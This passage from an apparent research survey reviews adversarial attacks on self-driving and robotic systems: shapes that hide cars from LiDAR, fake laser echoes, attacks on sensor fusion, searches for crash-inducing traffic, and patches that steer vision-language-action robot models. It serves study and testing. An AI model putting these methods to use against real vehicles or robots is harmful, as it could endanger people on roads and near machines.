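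A car counted as "hidden" in these results may still have been roughly located. Tu and colleagues count a car as detected only if the IoU is above 0.7. If a predicted box has the right size for a car 4 metres long but lies 80 cm too far forward, the IoU is 0.67 and the car counts as missed, though a self-driving car might still brake for it. The object also clearly lowered detection rates at the other thresholds the researchers plotted.

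Ordinary cargo can cause the same error. An unaltered couch on the roof hid 23.3% of cars from PIXOR, and a canoe hid 26.9%. When the researchers turned and shifted these objects and moved their vertices by up to 3 cm, the rates rose to 68.6% and 59.5%. The rate for a chair rose only from 14.1% to 23.3%. Part of the weakness comes from unfamiliar scenes, because KITTI contains few cars with furniture on top. After Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs, even a new object optimised against the retrained network hid only 14.4% of cars. But unfamiliarity can't explain all of the weakness, because the original sphere had little effect. All these tests are simulated.

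Hull and colleagues list a related attack, Adv3D, which optimises an object through a NeRF with expectation over transformation (EOT). They say it targets a LiDAR detector but class it as a texture attack. Colour barely affects a LiDAR scan, so Adv3D is doubtful evidence about LiDAR.

### False and missing echoes

An attacker can also interfere with the light that reaches the sensor, without changing any object. A false echo adds a point along the beam at the distance implied by its arrival time, even if nothing is there. Enough false points close together can be detected as a car or a pedestrian. A missing echo removes a point, and an object that loses most of its points may disappear from the detector's output. Both are scene attacks, but the attacker can't place false points freely because they have to lie along the sensor's beams.

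Tu and colleagues add that laser attacks are harder to set up than physical objects, and that the false points are difficult to keep consistent as the sensor moves. The sensor's design also matters. If a LiDAR fires at regular intervals, an attacker can predict when an echo is due. If the intervals vary randomly, false echoes appear at a different distance after each pulse and scatter instead of forming a surface. A sensor can also give its pulses a code and reject echoes without it. Success rates on sensors that lack these features are therefore a poor guide to success rates on sensors that have them. Neither feature protects against LiDAR-Adv or the rooftop object, because both attacks use physical objects that return real echoes.

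False objects also tend to lack a shadow. A solid object blocks the beams that hit it, which leaves an empty area behind it in the point cloud. If the sensor is 1.8 metres above a flat road, a barrier 1 metre high and 10 metres away hides the next 12.5 metres of road. False points block no beams, so the road behind them may still appear in the scan. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) checks each detected object by looking for points in the area it should hide. The check takes at most 0.021 seconds on average, and it still worked against an attacker who tried to evade it with up to 200 points.

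*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) applies the idea in reverse. An adversarial shape that evades the detector still blocks beams and leaves an empty area, or shadow, behind it. A shadow with no detected object in front of it may therefore indicate a hidden object. This could expose objects like those of LiDAR-Adv. It is less clear whether it would help with rooftop objects, because the system would have to connect the shadow to a car whose points are all still in the scan. Empty areas can also appear without an attack, for example when a surface returns too little light.

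### Whether a second sensor blocks the attack

Many self-driving systems combine LiDAR with cameras, which is called sensor fusion. The case for fusion as a defence is that an attack on one sensor leaves the others intact. Stickers can fool a camera but hardly change a LiDAR scan, and false laser echoes that fool a LiDAR have not been shown to fool a camera's detector. As long as one sensor is still right, some way of combining the sensors would give the right result.

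That argument has a gap even when an attacker targets only one sensor, because the system can't determine which sensor is wrong. Suppose a car brakes for anything that either sensor detects. An attacker must fool both sensors to hide an obstacle, but only one to make the car brake for a false object. If the car brakes only for objects that both sensors detect, false objects become harder to create, but real ones become easier to hide.

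Agreement between sensors can also be misleading. *SoK*, a review of 48 studies (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes a common matching rule in which the software projects the LiDAR's 3D box into the camera image and treats the two detections as one object if the boxes overlap enough. But a single camera does not measure depth directly, and a small box nearby can project to the same place as a larger one further away. The review cites an attack by Hallyburton and colleagues that keeps false LiDAR points consistent with the camera image, which makes them harder to detect.

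Khan and colleagues also simulated a coordinated attack that sent false signals to both the camera and the LiDAR. They report that it created convincing fake objects that single-sensor defences could not detect. The test was entirely digital, so it shows a weakness in the fusion logic but does not show that anyone could coordinate such signals on a road.

### One shape for camera and LiDAR

An object's shape affects both the pixels in an image and the distances in a scan, so an attacker doesn't need a separate method for each sensor. The 2021 paper by Cao and colleagues builds on this with an attack called MSF-ADV. In each round, it renders the same mesh twice, once as a camera image and once as a LiDAR scan, using the measured positions of the two sensors on the car. In simplified form, it minimises

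$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[s_C(t(S'))+s_L(t(S'))\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(S',S)$$

$S$ is the original object, $S'$ is the altered one, and $t$ moves and rotates the object at random. The scores $s_C$ and $s_L$ are the camera and LiDAR networks' confidence that an object is present. The last term keeps the surface smooth and above the road. A separate limit stops any vertex from moving more than 2 cm along any axis.

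The attack targeted Apollo and Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system. Both use late fusion, in which separate networks process the camera image and the LiDAR scan, and fixed rules combine their detections. Cao and colleagues paired two LiDAR networks from different versions of Apollo with two camera networks, Apollo's own and YOLOv3. They counted an attack as successful only if both networks in a pair missed the object. No rule for combining detections can recover an object that neither network detected.

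The simulated tests used 100 KITTI scenes for each type of object, selected because the tested systems always detected the unaltered version. The object stood 7 metres ahead of the car. The attack is white-box, and the attacker can record the target road in advance. Altered traffic cones and benches went undetected in every scene, and a child's toy car went undetected in 91% to 97%, depending on the pair of networks. When the limit on surface movement was 0.5 cm instead of 2 cm, the rate for cones was still 76%. Random dents with a similar average movement hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so surface damage alone does not explain the result. An evolutionary search hid it in 9%, even with twice as many candidates as the gradient search.

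The success rate stayed above 95% at 5 to 35 metres when the search averaged over positions and angles, and was about 80% when it did not. Toy cars made for one pair of networks also fooled the other pairs in about 75% of cases. The 105 participants in an online study generally found the adversarial cone no more suspicious than an ordinary one.

Cao and colleagues 3D-printed an adversarial cone at a scale of 1 to 6.67, set it on a paper road, recorded it with a phone camera and a real LiDAR, and enlarged the point clouds to full size. At 20 positions, all about 45 cm from the sensors, the fused system missed the adversarial cone 18 times and an ordinary cone once. With the older LiDAR network, which the researchers had not used in the search, it missed the adversarial cone 17 times and the ordinary cone 4 times. The positions all lay within a 6 cm by 6 cm square, so the test provides little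 evidence about a car approaching from further away. The researchers had lost access to their test vehicle, and their full-size road test covered only the LiDAR. They also ran the complete Apollo system in a simulator, where it drove into the adversarial cone.

MSF-ADV therefore shows that a second sensor is not enough by itself to prevent these attacks, at least for late fusion of a camera and a LiDAR. Fusion still makes an attack more demanding than printing a sticker, because the attacker has to fool two networks with one shape and know a great deal about both. Cao and colleagues suggest that sensors with very different viewpoints, or an added radar, might make the attack harder, but they tested neither.

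### Fusion inside the network

MSF-ADV does not address fusion done by a network. In early fusion, the system joins the two sensors' data or low-level features before it detects anything, so there are no separate lists of objects to compare. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) presents an attack on a detector that projects image features into 3D and merges them with LiDAR features. Because this detector is differentiable from end to end, the attacker can compute one gradient through both sensors' inputs. The attack optimises the shape and colours of a single mesh to work in any scene, and keeps the image and the LiDAR scan geometrically consistent.

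Joining features early may even help an attacker, since a disturbance from one sensor can affect everything the network calculates afterwards. Some systems work as a cascade, in which an image detector selects the region where a second network examines the LiDAR points. If the image detector misses an object, the second network never examines it, so the system loses much of the protection that a second sensor could provide. Hull and colleagues mention an attack by Abdelfattah and colleagues that changed the colours of objects so that YOLOv3 detected fewer of them in such a system.

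Tests on other sensors gave similar results. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs that combine a camera with radar. It applied eight kinds of disturbance to the images and three to the radar points, and measured the effects on object detection and depth estimation. Even moderate changes to the image caused severe errors. The paper attributes the greater sensitivity to image changes to the designs, which rely mainly on the camera and filter out or play down unreliable radar points. An attacker may therefore need to fool only the camera. The tests altered the sensors' data rather than the scene, so they show how errors spread through the fusion but not how easily a physical object could cause them.

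Only a small part of the published work covers fusion. Khan and colleagues found that most of the 48 studies they reviewed attack a single sensor, and that tests in real traffic are scarce. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, also lists the fragility of fusion among the problems researchers have overlooked.

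## Environments that make driving and flying agents fail

A self-driving car processes thousands of camera images on a single trip, and one wrong prediction rarely decides the outcome. If its detector misses a vehicle in one image but finds it in the next, the car's behaviour may not change. Small errors that persist can be worse. A car whose heading is off by 1 degree drifts half a metre sideways over 30 metres, though no single steering command looks like a serious mistake. Researchers therefore have to run the whole task, called an episode, and score the result to find out whether an attack makes an agent fail.

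Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, define attacks in terms of such episodes. An environment $E_\mu$ has scene parameters $\mu$, such as the layout of the road or the weather. At each step $t$, the agent $A$ receives an observation, usually an image, and responds with an action. The environment then changes its state and gives the agent a reward $r_t$. The episode score is the sum of the rewards, and the agent fails if the score is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$:

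$$Q(A,E_\mu)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,\qquad \text{failure if } Q(A,E_\mu)\le\epsilon$$

The attacker chooses $\mu$ before the episode starts and learns only the final score, so this is a black-box attack on the agent and the simulator together.

A pixel attack on a classifier is a special case with a single step. The parameters $\mu$ are the noise, and the observation is the image plus the noise. $Q$ is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely other class, or zero if the difference is negative, and the threshold is zero. If the classifier gives the correct class 0.7 and the most likely other class 0.2, $Q$ is 0.5. If noise changes these to 0.40 and 0.45, $Q$ is zero and the classifier has failed.

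For a driving agent, $Q$ is the share of five trips that it completes, and Hamdi and colleagues set $\epsilon$ at 0.6. An agent that completes three of the five trips therefore counts as failed, and a stricter definition of failure would lower the attack's success rate.

### Learning to produce bad environments

Hamdi and colleagues look for a range of bad environments, much as ViewFool looks for a range of bad viewpoints. They draw environments at random, run the agent in each and keep the 100 where it scores lowest. They then train a generative adversarial network (GAN) on those 100. The GAN's generator turns random numbers into new environments, while its other half is trained to distinguish them from the 100 examples. As training continues, the generator's environments come to resemble the bad ones. In a "boosted" version, the researchers add the generator's environments to the original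 pool, select the worst 100 again and train a new GAN.

The networks are small, and nearly all the computing time goes into running episodes. Each driving sample took 15 minutes, so the 1,000 samples needed about 250 hours.

The researchers tested the method on three tasks, all in simulation:

- The detector YOLOv3 looked for objects of 12 classes in images from Blender. Eight parameters set the camera's distance, the angles of the camera and the lamp, and the object's colour. A confidence of 0.3 or less in the correct class counted as failure.
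- A network that had learned to drive by imitation drove in CARLA. Three parameters set the height and tilt of its camera and the weather.
- A racing drone flew through gates in the simulator Sim4CV. Between three and five anchor points set the shape of the track, and passing 70% of the gates or fewer counted as failure.

The table shows how often the agent failed in the environments each method proposed. Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method, fits a smooth function to the sampled scores, and the researchers used that function to pick parameters with low predicted scores.

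| Task | Random | Gaussian process | GAN | Boosted GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, average of 12 classes | 45.7% | 45.3% | 74.5% | 80.5% |
| Driving straight | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Driving round one curve | 18% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Driving between two random points | 48% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Drone, 3 anchor points | 22% | 74% | 42% | 86% |
| Drone, 4 anchor points | 30% | 94% | 94% | 98% |
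| Drone, 5 anchor points | 16% | 44% | 86% | 92% |

With only three parameters, as in the driving tasks, the simpler method did as well as the GAN. The GAN's advantage was clearest in detection and on the most complicated tracks, which have eight and ten parameters.

The boosted GAN had high failure rates, but the environments it generated varied little. On a scale where every parameter runs from -1 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.552 for random five-point tracks, 0.202 for the first GAN's tracks and 0.003 for the boosted GAN's. The boosted GAN was therefore producing almost the same track every time, so its 92% is close to the failure rate on a single track and is weak evidence about the range of tracks that defeat the drone. When the driving agent had to travel between random points, the Gaussian process also made it fail every time, with a spread of 0.700 compared with the boosted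 GAN's 0.058.

The failures still revealed specific weaknesses. The driving agent handled changes in weather well but failed when its camera was slightly higher or tilted differently. It had trained in several kinds of weather but with only one camera position. The drone failed on sharp turns. With three anchor points, which left no room for sharp turns, the GAN instead put the gates very close together. YOLOv3 had the most trouble with objects seen from above, either from the front or from behind.

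Some of these weaknesses depended on crude 3D models. Viewpoints and lamp positions that the GAN had learned on a plain car model fooled YOLOv3 on that model in 96.4% of cases but never on a detailed car model, where random ones fooled it in 26.0% of cases. Those learned on the detailed model fooled YOLOv3 on the plain one in 90.4% of cases. Hamdi and colleagues also photographed a toy motorbike with a phone. YOLOv3 failed on 21% of the photographs taken from the GAN's viewpoints and 4.3% of those taken from random ones.

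### Traffic that causes collisions

On a road, other vehicles are the part of the scene that changes most. Several methods search for movements of other vehicles that make a driving system crash, and they have to keep those movements physically plausible. Most of them use the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. In its simplest form, a car at position $(x,y)$ with speed $v$, heading $\psi$, steering angle $\varphi$ and distance $\ell$ between its axles moves according to

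$$\dot x=v\cos\psi,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=\frac{v}{\ell}\tan\varphi$$

The search changes only acceleration and steering, so a car can't slide sideways or spin on the spot. With axles 2.5 metres apart and the wheels turned by 10 degrees, it drives in a circle of radius 14 metres. The model leaves out tyre grip and would allow the same circle at 30 metres per second, where the sideways force would be more than six times the car's weight. The search therefore also needs limits on acceleration and steering.

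*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) starts from real recordings of city traffic and changes the path of one nearby vehicle. It then edits the recorded LiDAR scans to match, removing the points that the vehicle now hides. The attack can therefore cause mistakes in perception as well as in planning, because the vehicle may hide a pedestrian on its new path. A black-box search tries 75 paths per scene, looking for collisions and for plans that differ greatly from what the human driver did.

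The table shows how often four driving systems planned a path that led to a collision within five seconds.

| System | Recorded traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IL (imitates the human driver directly) | 20.4% | 25.2% |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% |

The systems sometimes hit a vehicle or pedestrian whose path the attack had not changed. Scenes made for P3 also raised the other systems' collision rates, to between 22.2% and 26.4%. But P3 collided in 6.8% of the scenes made for IL, less often than in the original recordings.

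These were open-loop tests. Each system received one second of LiDAR data, planned five seconds of driving and followed that plan without using new sensor data. A real car would revise its plan many times in five seconds and might brake in time. The systems also collided in unaltered traffic that human drivers had got through safely, which suggests that open-loop testing inflates all the figures.

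Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, attack in a closed loop in CARLA, so the victim sees the other vehicles move and can react. They vary the steering and acceleration of one, two or four vehicles over 80 time steps, which for four vehicles makes 640 numbers. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{C}=\min_i\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} d_t^{\,i}+\lambda\,\phi_{\text{crash}}+\gamma\,\phi_{\text{off-road}}$$

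where $d_t^{\,i}$ is the distance between the victim and vehicle $i$ at time $t$. The other two terms are penalties for vehicles that come too close to each other or leave the road.

Changing one vehicle's steering affects this cost directly, by moving that vehicle, and indirectly, by changing what the victim sees and therefore where the victim goes. KING computes the gradient for only the direct effect. This makes the gradient slightly wrong, but the attacker can use an ordinary simulator and doesn't have to differentiate the renderer or the victim model.

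The main victim was a planner that receives a perfect map of its surroundings, so all its mistakes were in driving, not perception. With three minutes of computing per route, KING found a collision in 82.5% of cases, compared with 68.3% for the best of five black-box methods. Using the exact gradient lowered KING's rate to 75.8% because each round took longer. Even random search reached 66.7%, a sign of how fragile the planner was. The same planner collided on only 17.5% of routes through difficult junctions that CARLA's developers had designed by hand. A second victim, TransFuser, which drives with a camera and LiDAR, also collided far more often under attack.

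A vehicle can obey the bicycle model and still drive in a way that nobody would. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a method called STRIVE, which trains a network on recorded traffic to predict how all the vehicles in a scene might move next. The network describes each vehicle's future motion with a short code and estimates how likely that code is in real traffic. The attack changes all the vehicles' codes together, with a penalty for unlikely ones.

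The search weights each vehicle at each moment by $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the victim in metres, and divides each weight by the total, so it doesn't have to choose the attacking vehicle in advance. If two vehicles are 2 and 5 metres away at one moment, the nearer gets 95% of their combined weight. The search also penalizes the nearer vehicle less for unusual driving, because real traffic data contains no collisions and a full penalty would prevent them.

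STRIVE reduced the attacking vehicle's average acceleration to 0.98 metres per second squared, from 2.00 in a version that used only the bicycle model. The victim in the main test was a rule-based planner, again with perfect perception. It collided in 27.4% of the altered scenes and 1.2% of the originals. Many of these were head-on collisions that happened because the planner could not change lanes.

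### Collisions that no driver could avoid

A search that rewards collisions will also find unavoidable ones. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second with no room to swerve, and a lorry stops across its lane. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. If the lorry is 20 metres away, no driver could avoid hitting it, so the crash is not evidence that this driving system is worse than any other.

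The scene has to be solvable, which means that some driver $A^*$ would pass the test that the victim fails:

$$Q(A,E_\mu)\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad Q(A^*,E_\mu)>\epsilon \ \text{ for some } A^*$$

The condition ensures that there is a right answer, so the victim's response can be counted as wrong. The rule that a person must still recognise the object in an adversarial image serves the same purpose.

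Much then depends on what $A^*$ can do. If the driver takes half a second to react, the car in the example needs 35 metres to stop. A human driver would therefore hit a lorry 30 metres away, while a driver with instant reactions would avoid it.

AdvSim does not let the altered vehicle cross the path that the human driver took in the recording, so the victim can always avoid a collision by following that path. KING gives every scene to a rule-based driver that has access to the simulator's exact data and can predict the other vehicles' movements. This driver could not solve about 20% of the scenes. STRIVE runs a second search that holds the other vehicles to their dangerous paths and looks for a safe path for the victim. It found one for 86.8% of the rule-based planner's collisions. Unsolved scenes were most common when another vehicle hit the planner from behind, which Rempe and colleagues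 note is often the other driver's fault.

None of these checks is exact. They may count too many scenes as solvable, because a driver that knows how the traffic will move can solve scenes that an ordinary driver could not, or too few, because a search can miss a safe path. KING's rule-based driver collided on 3.7% of the hand-designed junction routes. Similarly, the failure rate alone on Hamdi and colleagues' drone tracks can't distinguish a track that is hard for the tested drone from one that no drone could fly.

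### Another agent's movements as the attack

In the traffic attacks, the other vehicles have to get in the victim's way, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that an opponent's movements can make an agent fail without any contact. Earlier work, such as *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), changed the pixels that game-playing agents receive, while Gleave and colleagues allow the attacker only to control another body in the same scene.

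The victims were simulated humanoid robots that had learned two-player games by playing against copies of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The robots had no cameras and observed the positions of the opponent's joints directly. The researchers kept each victim fixed and trained an adversary against it by trial and error for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for winning.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over by itself. A blocker that lay limp won less than 1% of games, so a strange sight alone was not enough to make the runner fall.

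The researchers then hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the blocker's observed position at a typical starting value. The runner did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the adversary had won through what the runner observed. It also settles whether the game was winnable, because the same runner could win easily when it couldn't see its opponent.

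The attack was weaker where the adversary had less freedom of movement. In sumo wrestling, a humanoid loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. It beat one victim in 88% of games but did worse than normal opponents against two others. The attack was weaker still with four-legged robots, where the victim observes 15 numbers for the adversary's joints instead of 24.

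When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against the adversary, the adversary's win rate dropped to about 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won as often as the first one originally had, this time by tripping the runner.

These games have a winner and a loser, so failure is easy to define. It is harder to define in driving, where even the best policy may be exploitable, as Gleave and colleagues point out. For example, a careful car should give way to a driver who cuts in, even though anyone can take advantage of this.

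### Attackers and testers

The same search can help someone cause a crash or prevent one. A tester can change anything in a simulator, but an attacker cannot raise the camera on someone else's car. The driving agent's sensitivity to camera height is therefore not a security threat, but it matters a great deal to a manufacturer that wants to install the same software in a taller vehicle.

An attack is a danger on the road only if someone could carry it out. KING's four vehicles follow paths computed against one victim's exact reactions, and four human drivers would struggle to match the timing to a tenth of a second. Someone willing to crash a car could also do so without an optimiser. AdvSim's scenes in which the victim hits a third party are more worrying, because the attacker could drive away unharmed. Training an adversarial policy takes millions of steps against a copy of the victim,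 which is possible if the attacker can buy the product and run its software. Gleave and colleagues argue that it is realistic to assume the victim never changes, since companies usually freeze a safety-critical model after testing it.

Claims about the quality of a driving system depend on whether the test environment is solvable. A tester learns nothing from a collision that nobody could avoid, though an attacker may be satisfied with it. Testers also need a variety of environments, while an attacker needs only one that works. The boosted GAN, with its single racetrack, is therefore more useful to attackers than to testers.

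Neither use gives an accident rate. KING's 82.5% is the share of deliberate searches for a collision that ended in one, so it doesn't measure how often collisions happen in ordinary traffic. *Safety2Drive* (2025) is explicitly a testing tool and combines the test items that standard regulations require with generated hazards, including bad weather and adversarial attacks.

### Current driving models

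Recent driving models such as UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive plan a path from camera images with a single trained system. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested UniAD and VAD in a closed loop with and without adversarial vehicles. Both models did clearly worse when the adversarial vehicles were present, and the paper attributes the failures to those vehicles' behaviour rather than to flaws in the generated images.

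NeuroNCAP is a closed-loop test in which a driving model encounters vehicles that are stationary or approaching from the front or side. According to *CriticalScenes* (2026), UniAD collided in 66.7% of runs and SparseDrive in 52.7%. Training SparseDrive further on generated dangerous scenes and giving it more paths to choose from reduced its collision rate to 28.2%. Adding paths alone raised the rate to 57.0%, so the improvement must come from the training. UniAD's collision rate fell only to 65.2%, although its open-loop results improved a lot.

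*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares training scenes aimed at a particular model with scenes not aimed at any particular model. The table shows NeuroNCAP collision rates after training.

| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Written by rules | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial, aimed at no particular model | 19.1% | 38.8% |
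| Adversarial, aimed at the model | 12.2% | 19.2% |

For DiffusionDrive, only the scenes aimed at its own weaknesses made much difference. Before any extra training, SparseDrive's collision rate was 52.7% in one paper and 28.0% in the other, so their set-ups must differ and their results can't be compared. Both papers found that open-loop scores predict closed-loop safety poorly, which is a reason for caution about AdvSim's figures too.

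Tests labelled "closed-loop" also vary widely in difficulty. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the other vehicles replay recorded movements and never react to the car under test. Bench2Drive, a widely used test in CARLA, counts a route as a success if the car completes it without breaking any rules, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). Each of its 220 routes is only about 150 metres long and contains one dangerous situation. The best model in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) succeeded on 71.97% of routes. It failed on the rest even though the models had already seen some of the test environments in training and the test involved no search for the model's weak points.

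## Objects that misdirect robots

A robot arm has to touch the objects it sees, so an attacker can exploit an object's shape as well as its appearance. A gripper with two flat fingers holds things by friction. If the coefficient of friction is 0.3, an object slips when the surfaces under the fingers tilt by more than about 17 degrees, so a few sloping patches in the right places can make it hard to pick up. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, list *Adversarial Grasp Objects* (2019) among earlier attacks in which subtle changes to shapes or pixels made grasps worse and less stable. Wang, Hu and Mu (2025), in *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, describe an early attack on indoor navigation agents by Liu and colleagues (2020), which altered the textures and 3D shapes of objects in the most important views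 along an agent's path. Later attacks optimised patches over several viewpoints, changed the appearance of a whole 3D object, or used lasers.

### From an image to a movement

Recent attacks mostly target vision-language-action (VLA) models, which move a robot according to a written instruction such as "put the bread in the basket". *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A visual encoder cuts each camera image into small squares and turns each square into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A language encoder does the same for each word, or part of a word, in the instruction. A large pretrained model, the backbone, combines the two sets and computes the next action.

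In OpenVLA, the victim model in most of these studies, an action consists of seven numbers. Three move the gripper along the spatial axes, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. The model picks each of the first six from 256 evenly spaced values (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*; not the Wang and Han cited elsewhere in this report). Choosing a movement is therefore a classification, but a wrong class may not help an attacker. Neighbouring values differ by only about 0.007, which hardly changes the movement, so the attacker has to push the choice many values away or push it slightly in the same direction repeatedly. Other models, such as π0 and RDT, generate continuous movements by refining random numbers instead of choosing from a list.

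As in driving, small errors can add up, because each action changes what the camera sees next. If $f$ is the model, $l$ the instruction, $\hat x_t$ the image of the altered scene and $\hat s_t$ the state of the arm and the objects, then

$$\hat a_t=f(\hat x_t,l),\qquad \hat s_{t+1}=\mathcal{T}(\hat s_t,\hat a_t)$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ stands for the physics of the scene. Suppose an attack pushes the gripper 1 mm to the left at every step, and the model corrects a tenth of its current error each time. The error levels off at 10 mm, where the correction cancels the push. If the model stops correcting, perhaps because the arm has reached a position that never occurred in training, the error is 20 cm after 200 steps. Li and colleagues warn that mistakes in perception grow as they pass into planning and action. In a VLA model, a mistake goes straight into a movement, with no separate planner that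 might reject it.

*Tex3D* gives more weight in its search to steps where the camera's view changes abruptly. In one example, the moment of grasping had a weight of 0.90 and the start of the episode 0.20. This weighting raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 82.1% with equal weights to 88.1%.

### Optimising for the wrong movement

Most of the simulated tests use LIBERO, a set of 40 robot-arm tasks in four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. An episode fails if the robot doesn't finish the task within a fixed number of steps.

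The 2024 white-box attacks by Wang and colleagues optimise a small, colourful patch to cause the largest possible error in OpenVLA's movements. One attack, UADA, averages the 256 possible values, weighted by the model's probabilities, because the average changes smoothly and so has a useful gradient. It then pushes the average towards whichever end of the range is further from the correct value. Another, UPA, treats the three position changes as a vector and turns it away from the intended direction. A targeted version makes the model output particular values.

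Wang and colleagues report increases in the failure rate of up to 100% in simulation and 43% on a real robot. When Xu and colleagues repeated the two untargeted attacks on LIBERO, OpenVLA failed in 97.4% of episodes under each attack, 46.7% with a patch of random noise, and 25.3% with no patch. The random patch is the fairer baseline because noise alone raised the failure rate.

These attacks normally use images from complete episodes. In a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, the attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 images, and the patch is tested on the rest of the episode. Their attack places the patch where the model's attention is strongest, then optimises it to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to cause sharp turns. With 30 images, it succeeded in 81.0% of cases on average, compared with 59% for UADA. These rates may not be comparable with those from other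 studies, because the 2026 study may have left out episodes that the model would have failed anyway. With 10 images, UADA's rate on the Long tasks was only 12.0%, yet in other studies OpenVLA fails 45% to 48% of those tasks without any attack.

### Disrupting the link between image and instruction

An attacker may know which encoder a robot uses without having the rest of the model. Xu and colleagues designed EDPA for this case. It needs the weights of the encoders but not of the backbone, and no knowledge of the robot. It tries to move each image square's embedding away from its original value and to change how the squares relate to the words of the instruction. With $\mathbf{p}_i$ for the embedding of square $i$ in the clean image, $\mathbf{p}'_i$ for the same square with the patch present, and $\mathbf{w}_j$ for word $j$, the attack increases

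$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)-\cos(\mathbf{p}'_i,\mathbf{w}_j)\big|$$

If the patch lowers the similarity between the square that contains a bowl and the word "bowl" from 0.6 to 0.1, that pair adds 0.5 to the sum.

A patch covering 5% of the image made OpenVLA fail in every episode. OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which also use a camera on the robot's wrist, failed less often. The optimised patches looked a little like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoders rely too much on the arm's appearance, because the arm fills much of nearly every training image.

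Needing the encoder's weights limits the attack, because developers often fine-tune the encoder for their own tasks. When Xu and colleagues made the patches on publicly available models and tested them on fine-tuned versions, average failure rates were 75% for OpenVLA, 30% for OpenVLA-OFT and 24% for π0. Random noise caused a 19% failure rate for π0, so the patches were only slightly more effective than noise against that model.

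### A natural-looking patch with a chosen effect

The patches described so far look like coloured noise, so someone tidying the workspace might remove them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents DURA, a method for making a patch that looks like an ordinary picture and steers the robot towards an action the attacker chooses, such as standing still. DURA adds some noise to a harmless picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. After each step, DURA adjusts the picture slightly to make the robot more likely to take the chosen action, while the diffusion model keeps the picture looking natural.

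With white-box access, the attacker uses a gradient to decide how to adjust the patch. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the model's actions and estimates the direction of each adjustment by testing many slightly different patches. The default is 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, or about 205,000 in total. That is feasible on the attacker's own copy of the model, but a company that monitors its robots' traffic would probably notice it.

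The table gives average failure rates on LIBERO for EDPA and DURA. The harmless patch is random noise for EDPA and the unaltered picture for DURA.

| Attack and access | Victim model | No patch | Harmless patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA, encoders only | OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| EDPA, encoders only | OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| EDPA, encoders only | π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |
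| DURA, white-box | OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 100% |
| DURA, black-box | OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86.0% |
| DURA, white-box | π0-FAST | 14.5% | 20.8% | 100% |
| DURA, black-box | π0-FAST | 14.5% | 20.8% | 100% |

DURA is a targeted attack, but these rates count every failed task, whether or not the robot did what the attacker wanted. Han and colleagues measured control separately and found that OpenVLA's movements matched the attacker's chosen action in 82.0% of steps under the white-box attack and 67.3% under the black-box attack, compared with 25.0% without a patch. The attacker therefore has considerable control, but less than the failure rates suggest.

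Han and colleagues also report "physical" results for OpenVLA, with failure rates of 100% for the white-box attack and 79.3% for the black-box attack. They optimised the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained with recordings of real robots, then evaluated it in LIBERO. These tests measured transfer between two versions of a model and involved no printer or camera. The researchers tested a printed patch against a real arm in one task, putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, continued when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This shows that the patch caused the stop, but they give no success rate.

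### Patterns that are really in the scene

EDPA was tested only in simulation, and all the LIBERO results in the table come from patches pasted into the camera image, so they are pixel attacks confined to one region. A pasted patch can stay the same size and in the same place while the camera moves, and the arm never passes in front of it. For models with two cameras, Xu and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each view because they could not calculate how one real patch would appear in both.

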